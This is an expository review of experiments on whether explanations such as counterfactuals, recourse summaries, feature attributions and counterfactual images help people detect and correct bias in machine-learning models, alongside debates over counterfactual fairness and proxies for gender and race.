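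With AReS, 90% of people said that the model was biased and 70% described the bias correctly. With the averages, only two of ten people noticed the bias and nobody described it correctly. The comparison was lopsided, so this is weaker evidence for group summaries than it looks. The bail model was itself a set of two-level rules, and AReS recovered it exactly, so the first group was effectively reading the model. Rawal and Lakkaraju found that the averages were incorrect and misleading, so it was reasonable for eight of the ten people who saw them to answer that it was hard to determine whether there was a bias.

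A follow-up study with 36 people used trained models that Rawal and Lakkaraju had made racially biased by trial and error. The percentages below are consistent with groups of nine people.

| Model | Summary | Said it was biased | Described the bias correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | AReS | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Neural network | Averages | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 88.9% | 66.7% |
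| Logistic regression | Averages | 88.9% | 44.4% |

AReS helped many more people notice the bias in the neural network, but not in the logistic regression. This is likely because individual recourses are easy to compute exactly for a logistic regression, so their averages were probably much more accurate than for the neural network. If so, the accuracy of a summary matters more than its format. With nine people per group, though, this is only a plausible explanation.

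Neither experiment measured whether people can detect a biased model, because every model was biased. The bias was also a known flaw, since the question mentioned race and the summaries were organised by race. Nobody judged a model from a single counterfactual, so the results do not directly show that many are better than one.

### When refused women need less than refused men

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, argue that a counterfactual for one person may make a model that is biased overall look unbiased. They also show that a summary of many counterfactuals can mislead if it leaves out how many people each rule applies to or overstates what those people would need to change.

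Their method, GLOBE-CE, finds one direction of change for a whole group, such as "more income and a smaller loan, in fixed proportion", and lets each person move a different distance along it. A single fixed change would be too small for some people and larger than necessary for others. A person with features *x* moves to *x* + *k*δ, where δ is the group's direction and *k* is the smallest multiple that reverses that person's refusal. To choose δ, the program tries many random changes of equal size and keeps the one that reverses the most refusals. The user can then compare how far the members of each group have to move.

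Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and gave half of them AReS explanations and the other half GLOBE-CE explanations. Seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. The analysis included 16 people, eight for each method, and everyone judged the same two models.

| Model | Method | Said there was a bias | Described it correctly |
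|---|---|---|---|
| First | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| First | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Second | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the first model, both groups saw the same rules, but the GLOBE-CE version added the number of changes in each rule and the percentage of refused people it applied to. Some refused men needed a job and property, while women in a similar position needed a job, property and savings. The other refused people needed only healthcare. Without the percentages, the rules look worse for women.

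The percentages reverse that impression. Among refused women, 90% needed only healthcare and 10% needed the three changes, an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 changes. Among refused men, 10% needed only healthcare and 90% needed the two changes, an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. Ley and colleagues call such a difference a recourse bias, and the correct answer was that the bias was against men.

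The participants who saw AReS could not have worked this out. They got the answer wrong because the question was about recourse, but they had not necessarily missed anything important about the model. The model does require savings from women and not from men, which Ley and colleagues call a model bias against women.

A model can easily have these two biases in opposite directions. Suppose five women and five men with matching records apply for loans under the gender model. In each group, the records are worth 4, 30, 34, 36 and 38 points, and the model adds 12 points for each man. The threshold is 40, so the model refuses all five women, who need 11.6 more points on average. It approves four of the men and refuses the fifth, who has 16 points and needs 24 more. The refused man therefore needs about twice as many extra points as the average refused woman, even though the model favours men.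 The bonus lifts the four men who were close to the threshold above it, so only the man furthest from it is refused.

The sound model can have a recourse bias too, if the women it refuses have lower incomes than the men it refuses. So a summary of what each group must change is useful for measuring the burden on refused people, but it is a poor test of whether a model uses gender. A much more direct test is to change only a woman's gender to male and see whether the decision changes.

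The second model was biased against an invented group of foreign workers, who needed larger changes to get credit. AReS probably did badly here because its summary was poor. In Ley and colleagues' computer tests of other models on the same credit data, AReS rules covered at most 5.4% of refused people, while GLOBE-CE covered between 58% and 100%. As in the racial bias experiments, better summaries helped people find a bias that was there. But both models had recourse bias, so there is no measure of how often people would report such a bias when it was absent.

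### Giving people a number

A simpler summary is the percentage of decisions that stay the same when the attribute changes. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) tested this on programs that classify online comments, using alterfactuals. An alterfactual changes part of an input as much as possible while leaving the output the same, to show that the part does not matter to the model. For example, it might replace "she" with "he" throughout a comment.

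Nguyen and colleagues argue that individual predictions cannot show how biased a model is. They therefore changed all the gender words in 500 comments and wrote one sentence for each model, saying how often its decisions stayed the same. The more biased the model, the lower this percentage should be. A decision counts as the same only if the model's confidence also moves by no more than five percentage points, so the percentage also reflects some score shifts that don't flip the decision.

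One study recruited 149 crowdworkers and excluded 29 who rushed or failed an attention check. Participants read sentences for two models and chose the model they thought was less gender-biased. The three models compared had bias scores of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7% on an automatic test. Participants did better than chance on all three pairs.

| Bias scores of the pair | p-value | Approximate share of correct answers |
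|---|---|---|
| 17.1% and 0.7% | 0.026 | 64% |
| 17.1% and 5.5% | 0.003 | 72% |
| 5.5% and 0.7% | < 0.001 | 90% |

The shares in the last column are estimates from the reported test statistics. People did worst on the pair with the largest difference in bias. There is no obvious reason for this, and with about 40 answers per pair, some of it may be chance.

This experiment comes closer to testing detection than the recourse studies do, because people had to tell a more biased model from a less biased one. One model had almost no bias, so calling everything biased would not have helped them. But the task was much easier than detection, because the software had already found and counted the relevant cases, and participants only had to realise that a higher percentage meant less bias. The results show that many people can use such a percentage, but they don't show that people could have spotted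 the bias by reading the comments.

A larger set of statistics is harder to understand. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It shows how fairly a system suggests job vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates, with biases by age, gender and language fluency built into the data. The dashboard gives each group four scores:

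- How its rate of suggestions compares with the average.
- How that rate compares with the rate for the most favoured group.
- How consistently the system treats similar candidates.
- How often a suggestion flips when the protected attribute changes.

It combines the four into an overall score, using weights the user can adjust. The first two are group statistics computed without counterfactuals.

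Participants chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that experienced the most bias. Of the 70 people, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Only four of the wrong answers named an actual group, so most failures were vague or confused answers rather than misread scores.

This is a fairly modest result for a task that was essentially finding the worst score on a screen. The question also implied that some group was at a disadvantage, so it did not test whether people would recognise a fair system. Because everyone used the same dashboard, there is no way to tell whether the flip rate added anything to the plain group statistics.

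People who understood the scores better were not detectably more likely to name the right group. Verheyden and colleagues tested people's knowledge before and after they used the dashboard, and the median result rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Neither test result predicted who would answer correctly, and neither did people's own sense of how well they understood the tool. Someone can point to the group with the lowest score without knowing what the score measures. That may be enough to raise a concern, but not to decide whether the difference is unjust or what to do about it.

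The main predictor of success was time spent on the task (p = 0.011), and Verheyden and colleagues recommend repeated sessions with such tools. But they did not assign anyone to work for longer, so the slower participants may have done better because they were more careful, not because the extra time helped.

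## Do people notice bias that works through a proxy, and do they correct the bias they notice?

Every flip described so far came from changing one of the model's inputs, such as race, a name or a pronoun. Many real models do not receive the protected attribute, so they can favour one group only through a proxy.

### Why changing gender can reveal nothing

One example is the college model, the variant of Ines's loan model that gives the 12 points to anyone who did not attend a women's college. Changing the recorded gender changes no applicant's score, so an auditor would find a flip rate of zero. The college model penalises fewer women than the gender model, since most women attend mixed universities, but those it penalises lose the same 12 points.

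This model meets the standard of "fairness through unawareness", which counts an algorithm as fair if it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) argues that this standard is too weak because it permits proxies. The paper proposes judging fairness by changing the attribute together with everything it causes.

### Changing what gender causes

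A model is counterfactually fair if it would have made the same prediction for a person whose protected attribute had been different, after allowing for how that difference would have changed the rest of the person's record. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody recorded and that A does not affect, and Ŷ the prediction. The definition requires, for every possible a, a′, x and y:

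P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "set to". Both sides start from the same facts about the actual person, and only the right-hand side gives that person a different attribute. Computing it requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. There are three steps, shown here for Ines:

1. Infer her background factors, such as her academic ability, from her actual record.
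2. Set her gender to male.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on gender, and run the lender's model on the new record.

If gender affects only the choice of college, Ines would have gone to a mixed college had she been a man. She would then have scored 44 points and got the loan. The college model is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though changing only the gender entry never changes its decision.

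By this standard, a direct flip can also raise a false alarm. Kusner and colleagues describe a hypothetical car insurer whose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an invented example, suppose that a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that race, and that their accident risk equals their aggression. The table shows predictions for a member of that race with an aggression of 3 and therefore a preference of 5.

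| Insurer's rule | Actual prediction | After changing only race | After changing race and its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk = preference for red | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk = preference for red, minus 2 for that race | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first rule doesn't use race, and it overcharges this driver. The second uses race to remove the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving, and it gets the risk right. A test that changes only the driver's race would therefore flag the second rule as biased but not the first.

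The result depends heavily on the causal model, though. Suppose women in Ines's profession earn less for the same work, and that as a man she would have earned £60,000. The sound model would then give her 40 points, enough for approval, so it also fails, even though it uses only income, the loan and missed payments. Kusner and colleagues accept such consequences. Their simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only information that the protected attribute does not cause, although they mention variants that allow some of its effects. A later defence, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), grants that counterfactual fairness comes with all the demands of causal modelling, and that deciding which attributes to protect is a value judgement.

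### Can anyone change gender and nothing else?

Some critics think counterfactual tests for bias rest on a misunderstanding of gender and race. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley as its main example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the more competitive ones. Causal analysts separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department. They ask what would happen if sex changed and the department stayed the same. This assumes modularity, meaning that one causal mechanism can change while the others work as before.

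Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it with being Catholic, which largely consists of things like attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the authority of the Pope. It would be odd to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding those things constant. Similarly, they think that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If sex had no such associations, rejecting women would be like rejecting people with attached earlobes, which might be irrational or unkind but would not be wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is.

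This objection fits Ines's case well because women's colleges admit few or no men, so a man with her exact record would be a very strange applicant. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about race. If someone changes an applicant's race from Black to white but leaves Howard University, a historically Black university, on the résumé, the degree no longer has the same social meaning.

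Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no counterfactual test can detect discrimination by itself. Calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so anyone who makes that claim needs an account of the social category and a moral theory of fair treatment.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experimenters do not have to change race itself. In a 2004 study, researchers randomly assigned names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than résumés with typically Black names. The names signaled race, so changing them showed how employers responded to it. The researchers had used a survey to check which race people associated with each name, and dropped names such as Jerome that respondents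 did not reliably associate with Black people.

Weinberger also uses an invented society from Kohler-Hausmann's work, in which people step off the pavement for royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Giving a commoner a cape and stick is a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat royals differently, even though it does not make the commoner royal or explain why the society has royals.

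The reply is even more convincing for software, because gender in a lender's file is an input that an auditor can always change before running the calculation again. The result shows what the model computes for the changed record, even if no real person could have that record. It does not show whether the model wrongs anyone, and Weinberger agrees that his kind of test cannot show that either.

But the reply does not help much with discrimination through indirect proxies, which Weinberger explicitly sets aside as more complicated. The difficulty is deciding what to change along with the attribute, and he discusses a legal dispute that illustrates it. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we change the employee's sex but not the spouse's, we get a woman married to a man. She would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. If we hold sexual orientation fixed instead,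 we get a woman married to a woman. She would have lost the job too, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation.

Mossé and colleagues propose a way to make that choice explicit. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet, and require the analyst to list those features. Changing race then means changing the listed features. An auditor who treats college as part of gender would change both of Ines's entries and find that the college model's decision flips. Another auditor might include income as well and conclude that even the sound model is biased. The method does not settle which auditor is right, but comparing their lists shows exactly where they disagree.

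### A loan model that uses gender or university

Experimenters can avoid much of this dispute by creating the proxy themselves. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper. They gave each borrower an invented gender, chosen so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then assigned each borrower a university based on that gender, using women's colleges and mixed ones with similar rankings. University therefore predicts repayment because it correlates with gender.

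Some models were trained with gender as an input and others with university. The explanation was a feature attribution, a bar chart showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards repaying on time or late. Of the 350 people in the analysis, 206 saw these charts and 144 did not. Everyone saw the model's prediction and six facts about each applicant, including either gender or university.

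Each participant judged ten applicants, received some information about the model's bias, and then judged ten more. In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by parity, the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men. The model's parity was therefore 0.67.

Nobody mentioned fairness during the first round, so participants had no warning of the bias. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system was fair across genders. Before the second round, everyone learned that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% guideline used in US anti-discrimination law. Some of the people with a university model also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest received only a general warning about proxies,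 with postcodes and race as the example.

The table shows the average changes. An asterisk marks those that were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What changed | Biased feature | Fairness rating | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts added | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Charts added | University | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no charts | Gender | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosed, no charts | University | −0.21 | +0.04 |
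| Bias and college link disclosed, no charts | University | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with charts | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosed, with charts | University | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with charts | University | −0.66* | +0.16* |

The first two rows show that charts made people much more critical of the model that used gender, but not of the one that used university. Participants without charts also saw each applicant's gender, so seeing gender alone does not explain the drop in that model's rating. A general distrust of models that come with charts does not explain it either, since that would have lowered the university model's rating too. This is not a full test of detection, because every model participants rated was biased.

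The participants' comments suggest why they missed the proxy. People who saw a negative bar next to a women's college often took it as information about the college. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college", and another described a mixed college as "listed as a good one". After learning that the model was biased, one participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still did not know how to find discrimination in the charts. People who generally trusted AI more were also less likely to call the university model unfair.

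### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

Participants who saw charts made less fair decisions with both kinds of model. Charts reduced the share of women they approved by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 points when it used university, but hardly changed the share of men they approved. So the people who had become most critical of the model also followed its bias more closely than people who saw no charts.

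Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise an unfair prediction, which fits some of the comments. One person agreed with a favourable prediction for a man "because according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan". A bar for gender can mean that the model penalises women, but people can also read it as evidence that women repay late more often. Someone who reads it that way has noticed the bias but has a reason to follow it rather than correct it.

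However, part of the effect may come from the scoring. With charts, participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict that she would repay on time or to stay neutral. Goyal and colleagues counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, so if the model had predicted late repayment, the answer counted as a refusal, even when the participant chose it to avoid using gender.

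The charts also appeared to improve accuracy, by 4 points for gender and 2 for university, but this is poor evidence of better judgment. Goyal and colleagues scored accuracy against estimated outcomes that included the link they had planted between gender and repayment, so decisions that followed the bias were often scored as correct.

Disclosure worked best with charts. Without charts, a general warning about the bias made no significant difference to ratings or parity. Also telling people about the link between colleges and gender lowered the fairness rating but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. With charts, even the general warning improved both ratings and parity for the university model, and the full disclosure improved them more.

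This improvement overstates the benefit of explaining a model and disclosing its bias together, because the charts had already reduced parity before the disclosures raised it. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both charts and full disclosure with people who had neither. With both, parity was only 0.03 higher for the university model and 0.01 higher for the gender model, and neither difference was significant. The disclosures seem mostly to have reversed the reduction caused by the charts. Practice may also account for some of the change, because no group judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure.

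Informed participants corrected little of the bias, even though approving just one more of the five women than the model did would have made the two rates equal. They judged applicants one at a time, and could not work out which woman to approve just from knowing that the model was biased on average. Some could not remember which colleges were for women. One deferred to the model, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

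Goyal and colleagues tested only feature attributions, so their results do not show how people would respond to counterfactuals or similar cases. A sensitivity explanation would probably have the same weakness. Readers told that an applicant would have been approved with a degree from Kenyon College, a mixed college, could easily conclude that Kenyon is better. Similar cases might work better if they paired otherwise similar applicants from women's and mixed colleges and showed the model's prediction for each. One participant made a comparison like this without any chart. After learning that the gender model was biased, this person overrode its prediction for a woman because it had made a favourable one for a man with the same occupation. This is only one comment, but it shows how a comparison can give people a reason to change a decision.

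### More overrides, but not better ones

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports a related experiment in which participants decided from short biographies whether people were professors or teachers. The researchers trained one model to use gendered words and another to use words relevant to the job. Both models gave the same recommendations in the experiment, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, so only the explanations varied. Participants saw either the most influential words highlighted or no explanation.

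Highlighting gendered words lowered fairness ratings, and people who gave lower ratings overrode the AI more often. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. They classified more women as professors whether or not the women were professors, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Such changes can still make the error rates for men and women more equal. Suppose the AI labels 20 women as teachers and half of them are really professors. If participants change eight of these labels at random, they will on average correct four mistakes and make four new ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the number of women professors labelled as teachers falls from ten to six. Schoeffer and colleagues found this kind of shift when people saw gendered words, and the gaps between men's and women's error rates were smaller. They argue that achieving fairness by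 moving errors around is different from achieving it by correcting mistakes.

The task-relevant words had the opposite effect. People followed the stereotyped recommendations more closely, for example by classifying more men as professors even when they were teachers, and the gaps in error rates grew. This is consistent with the university model in the loan experiment. An explanation can make biased recommendations more persuasive when its reasons look relevant to the task.

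Openly gendered reasons made decisions fairer in the biography experiment and less fair in the loan experiment. The first measured fairness by error rates and the second by approval rates, so the results are not directly comparable. The tasks themselves may also explain some of the difference. Few people would think that a pronoun is evidence of someone's occupation, but a participant may well believe that a lending model reflects a real difference in how men and women repay.

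Financial incentives can make people even more tempted to use such patterns. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked people to act as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York. Participants earned half the difference between their bid and the client's budget if the bid was at least as high as the host's hidden asking price, and nothing if it was lower. The best strategy was to bid just above the asking price.

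In the Airbnb listings, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 and white hosts $161.80, even after Wang and colleagues had matched listings on features such as size, reviews and neighbourhood. They trained a high-bias and a low-bias model to predict the asking price. Some participants used one of these models, with or without a feature attribution, and a control group had no AI. The attribution coloured each feature by its effect on the prediction. For the high-bias model, it consistently showed that being Black lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

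Both the high-bias model and explanations made people's bids less fair across racial groups, partly because people did not follow the AI equally for all hosts. For example, the high-bias model's predictions lowered bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts. When participants later bid without AI, their decisions no longer showed significant unfairness, so the effect seems to have been short-lived.

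The explanation showed people that Black hosts were likely to accept less, and the payment scheme rewarded them for using that information, so this result doesn't show that they failed to notice the role of race. Real lenders and employers often have similar incentives. An explanation that could help an auditor stop a profitable form of discrimination may also help a decision-maker practise it.

In each round of this experiment, participants saw two consecutive listings that were very similar except for the host's race. The second screen repeated the participant's first bid and, where there was an AI, its first prediction. Similar pairs might help people notice a proxy, but in this experiment race was stated openly. And because every participant saw these pairs, the experiment cannot show whether the comparison made anyone fairer.

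### Do bias charts make parole decisions fairer?

The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues could show at most that a warning about bias makes people more careful. People decided more fairly with bias charts than alone, but the charts were random and the recommendations were balanced, so the AI had no real bias for them to correct.

Even that conclusion is doubtful, because participants made different numbers of decisions in the three conditions: 8 on their own, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and charts. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for two groups, such as men and women, and took the absolute difference. Even an unbiased person will usually have a gap by chance. For example, someone who correctly judges three of four women and two of four men has a gap of 25 percentage points. Since the measure ignores which group did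 better, averaging over participants does not cancel these gaps out, and they shrink only as each person makes more decisions.

Chance alone would produce some gap between a participant's accuracy rates for the two groups. Average accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions, so suppose that every decision has a 60% chance of being correct, regardless of group, and that a participant judges *n* people in each group. The difference between the two accuracy rates then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*), and its average absolute size is about 0.8 times that. This gives average gaps of roughly 28, 20 and 14 percentage points for 4, 8 and 16 people per group. The gaps in the table are slightly smaller because they are calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

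| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected by chance | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Chance alone would produce almost all of the decline. The reported gaps are somewhat smaller than the calculation predicts, probably because real decisions vary less than independent random ones. For example, half of the candidates in each group had reoffended, so a participant who granted parole to everyone would be 50% accurate for both groups, with no gap.

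A small real effect is still possible, because the gaps with charts are about a fifth below the chance figure, while those with recommendations alone are 10% to 13% below it. But other differences in how people made their decisions could also explain this difference. Participants agreed with the AI about equally often with the charts (56.6%) and without them (58.9%).

Daish and colleagues report that they checked for this problem before the study by running a simulation with synthetic data, and found that the variability introduced by the different numbers of questions was not significant. They describe the simulation in two sentences and give no figures, so readers cannot check how it worked. Its conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the calculation above.

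The existing data are enough to test whether the number of decisions explains the result. The test would draw eight decisions per participant from each condition, with the same mix of groups and outcomes, and recalculate the gaps. If the gaps were still smaller with charts after many such draws, the number of decisions could not explain the result.

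## Do counterfactual images show people what an image classifier relies on?

Most of the models described so far received named inputs, such as income, race or college, which an auditor can change directly. An image classifier receives only pixels, and no single pixel records a patient's skin tone or the hospital that took the X-ray. To test whether the classifier uses one of these properties, an auditor needs a new image that differs from the original in that property and, ideally, in nothing else.

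### Why heat maps cannot separate colour from shape

The most common explanation for an image classifier is a heat map. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag because the tag occupies its own corner of the X-ray, although people may not understand the highlight if nobody has mentioned tags. Heat maps are much less useful for properties that occupy the same pixels. If one classifier recognises an animal by its red colour and another by its rounded body, both heat maps will highlight the animal. The map for the shape classifier may be brighter along the edges, but readers would have to guess what this means.

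Other properties have no particular location. A pink tint covers a whole photograph, and posture depends on how different parts of the body are arranged. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that heat maps suit dermatology poorly, because signs such as several colours of pigment overlap or spread across the image. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) note in *GANterfactual* that the relevant information in medical images often lies in texture and structure.

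A counterfactual image can show what kind of change matters as well as where. For the colour classifier, the counterfactual would be the same rounded animal in blue, and for the shape classifier, a red animal with an angular body. This works only if the method changes nothing else and people notice the relevant changes.

### Two invented animals

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can read such images correctly. They wrote a program, Two4Two, that draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other is mostly moved inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. The program can also vary the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background colour.

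The position of the movable legs is a number from 0 to 1. Every animal below 0.48 is a Peeky and every animal above 0.52 is a Stretchy. In between, both are equally likely, so a network needs other information to do better than chance. Sixt and colleagues planted two biases:

- **Colour.** In the ambiguous range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Outside it, the colours gradually become evenly mixed. Colour therefore helps the network exactly where the legs do not.
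- **Shape.** Clear Peekies consist mostly of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks. In the ambiguous range, shape is random, so it adds nothing to what the legs already reveal.

The trained network classified 96.7% of test images correctly. To find out what it had learned, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and measured how much the network's score changed. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in score changes that a linear fit to the attribute explains.

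| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Shape has a fairly consistent effect on the score, whereas bending raises it in some images and lowers it in others. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant, even though bending flips the prediction almost as often as shape does.

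### Turning a changed score back into an image

An ordinary network discards information as it processes an image. Many different images can end up with the same features, so no calculation can recover the original image from its features. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible neural network, in which a program can undo every step. For example, one step might leave half of the numbers unchanged and use them to calculate how far to stretch and shift the other half. Because the first half is unchanged, the program can repeat that calculation and then reverse the stretch and shift.

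A counterfactual image then takes four steps:

1. The network φ turns the image *x* into a list of features, *z* = φ(*x*).
2. It computes a score, *w*·*z* + *b*, by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant.
3. The program adds a multiple of the weights to the features, giving *z* + α*w*. This changes the score by α(*w*·*w*).
4. The network runs backwards and produces the new image, φ⁻¹(*z* + α*w*).

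As an invented example with only two features, let *z* = (−1, 1), *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = 0, and suppose that a negative score means Peeky and a positive score means Stretchy. The score is −2 + 1 = −1, so the network predicts Peeky. Adding 0.4*w* changes the features to (−0.2, 1.4) and the score to 1, so the network now predicts Stretchy. Running the network backwards then shows what an animal with those new features looks like.

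A step along *w* is the shortest change to the features that produces a given change in the score. It may not be the smallest visible change, because one feature may affect several aspects of the image. Part of the training encourages realistic images, but the method does not force the background to stay exactly the same.

### Are counterfactuals better than sorted pictures?

An explanation is worth producing only if people learn more from it than they could from the model's predictions. Sixt and colleagues therefore included a simple baseline, a grid of ordinary images sorted by the model's score. Its five columns run from "very certain for Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain for Stretchy". Anyone who can run a model can make such a grid. Simple inspection of this kind sometimes exposes a bias. For example, Sixt and colleagues mention that Twitter's users discovered that its image-cropping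 algorithm favoured white people.

Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people with academic degrees to three groups, each of which saw 50 images. One group saw the sorted grid. Another saw ten rows of counterfactuals, each showing one animal redrawn at five different scores. The third group saw automatically discovered concepts. To find these, a program split the network's internal activity into ten components, and the researchers kept the five most closely related to the score. They illustrated each component with example images and highlighted the matching regions.

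All participants watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system and explained why. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people in the final analysis.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
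| Legs' position | Relevant | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Shape | Relevant | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | About 32% |

The difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not significant overall (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped significantly with the legs and colour but did significantly worse for the background (p = 0.033 for both colour and background). Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance, but they corrected for the number of tests.

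Averaged over the attributes, people with counterfactuals recognized a relevant attribute 91% of the time and wrongly called an irrelevant one relevant 25% of the time, compared with 79% and 17% for people with sorted images. Part of the improvement in recognizing relevant attributes may come from a greater readiness to call attributes relevant. That cannot explain all of it, because people with counterfactuals were no more likely to wrongly call posture relevant.

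The written answers suggest that colour was hard to find in the sorted grid because many participants expected every image to fit the rule. One reasoned that if colour mattered, all the animals of one kind would have the same colour. Most people who argued this way missed the bias. Counterfactuals partly avoid this problem because the colour shifts consistently as each animal changes from Peeky to Stretchy, so someone who expects a rule without exceptions will find one.

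The exclusions make the results somewhat less certain. Sixt and colleagues excluded and replaced 145 people, for reasons such as failing a test twice or skipping a video, before they had 240 complete responses. Two annotators then removed another 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding: 18 from the counterfactual group, 9 from the sorted-image group and 21 from the concept group.

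If counterfactuals confused more people, excluding those people makes the method look better than it is. A rough check is to assume that everyone the annotators removed would have scored 50%. The overall averages would then be about 77% in both groups, but the advantage for colour would remain, at 75% against 58%.

### Why concepts did worse than guessing

People who saw concepts scored well below the 50% that random answers would give. They called the irrelevant attributes relevant about 75% of the time and the relevant ones only 37% of the time. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. One participant ruled out the legs because the highlighted area always covered at least the whole animal. Another saw that the animal was highlighted but could not tell whether its colour, shape or rotation was the reason, a problem that heat maps also have.

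The highlights came from a coarse eight-by-eight grid, so they could easily spill over the animal's edges. This may be why 81% of the group thought the background mattered.

The result does not count against every kind of concept explanation. Even the five selected concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), so they would have been poor guides to this network however well people understood them. The experiment also did not test concepts defined by hand. An analyst who suspected that the network relied on colour could have defined a "red" concept and measured the network's sensitivity to it.

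### A slight change in the background

The false alarms about the background most likely arose because the counterfactuals changed it slightly and some people noticed. Sixt and colleagues used a separately trained network to measure each attribute in the counterfactuals. Between the lowest and highest scores, the legs' position changed by 0.66 on average, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.045, all on scales from 0 to 1.

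Of the 62 people in the counterfactual group, 29 wrote that the background did not change and concluded correctly that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 decided that the background was relevant and 9 decided that the change was too slight to matter. Only 13 people in the group got this question wrong, so noticing the change probably explains nearly all the errors.

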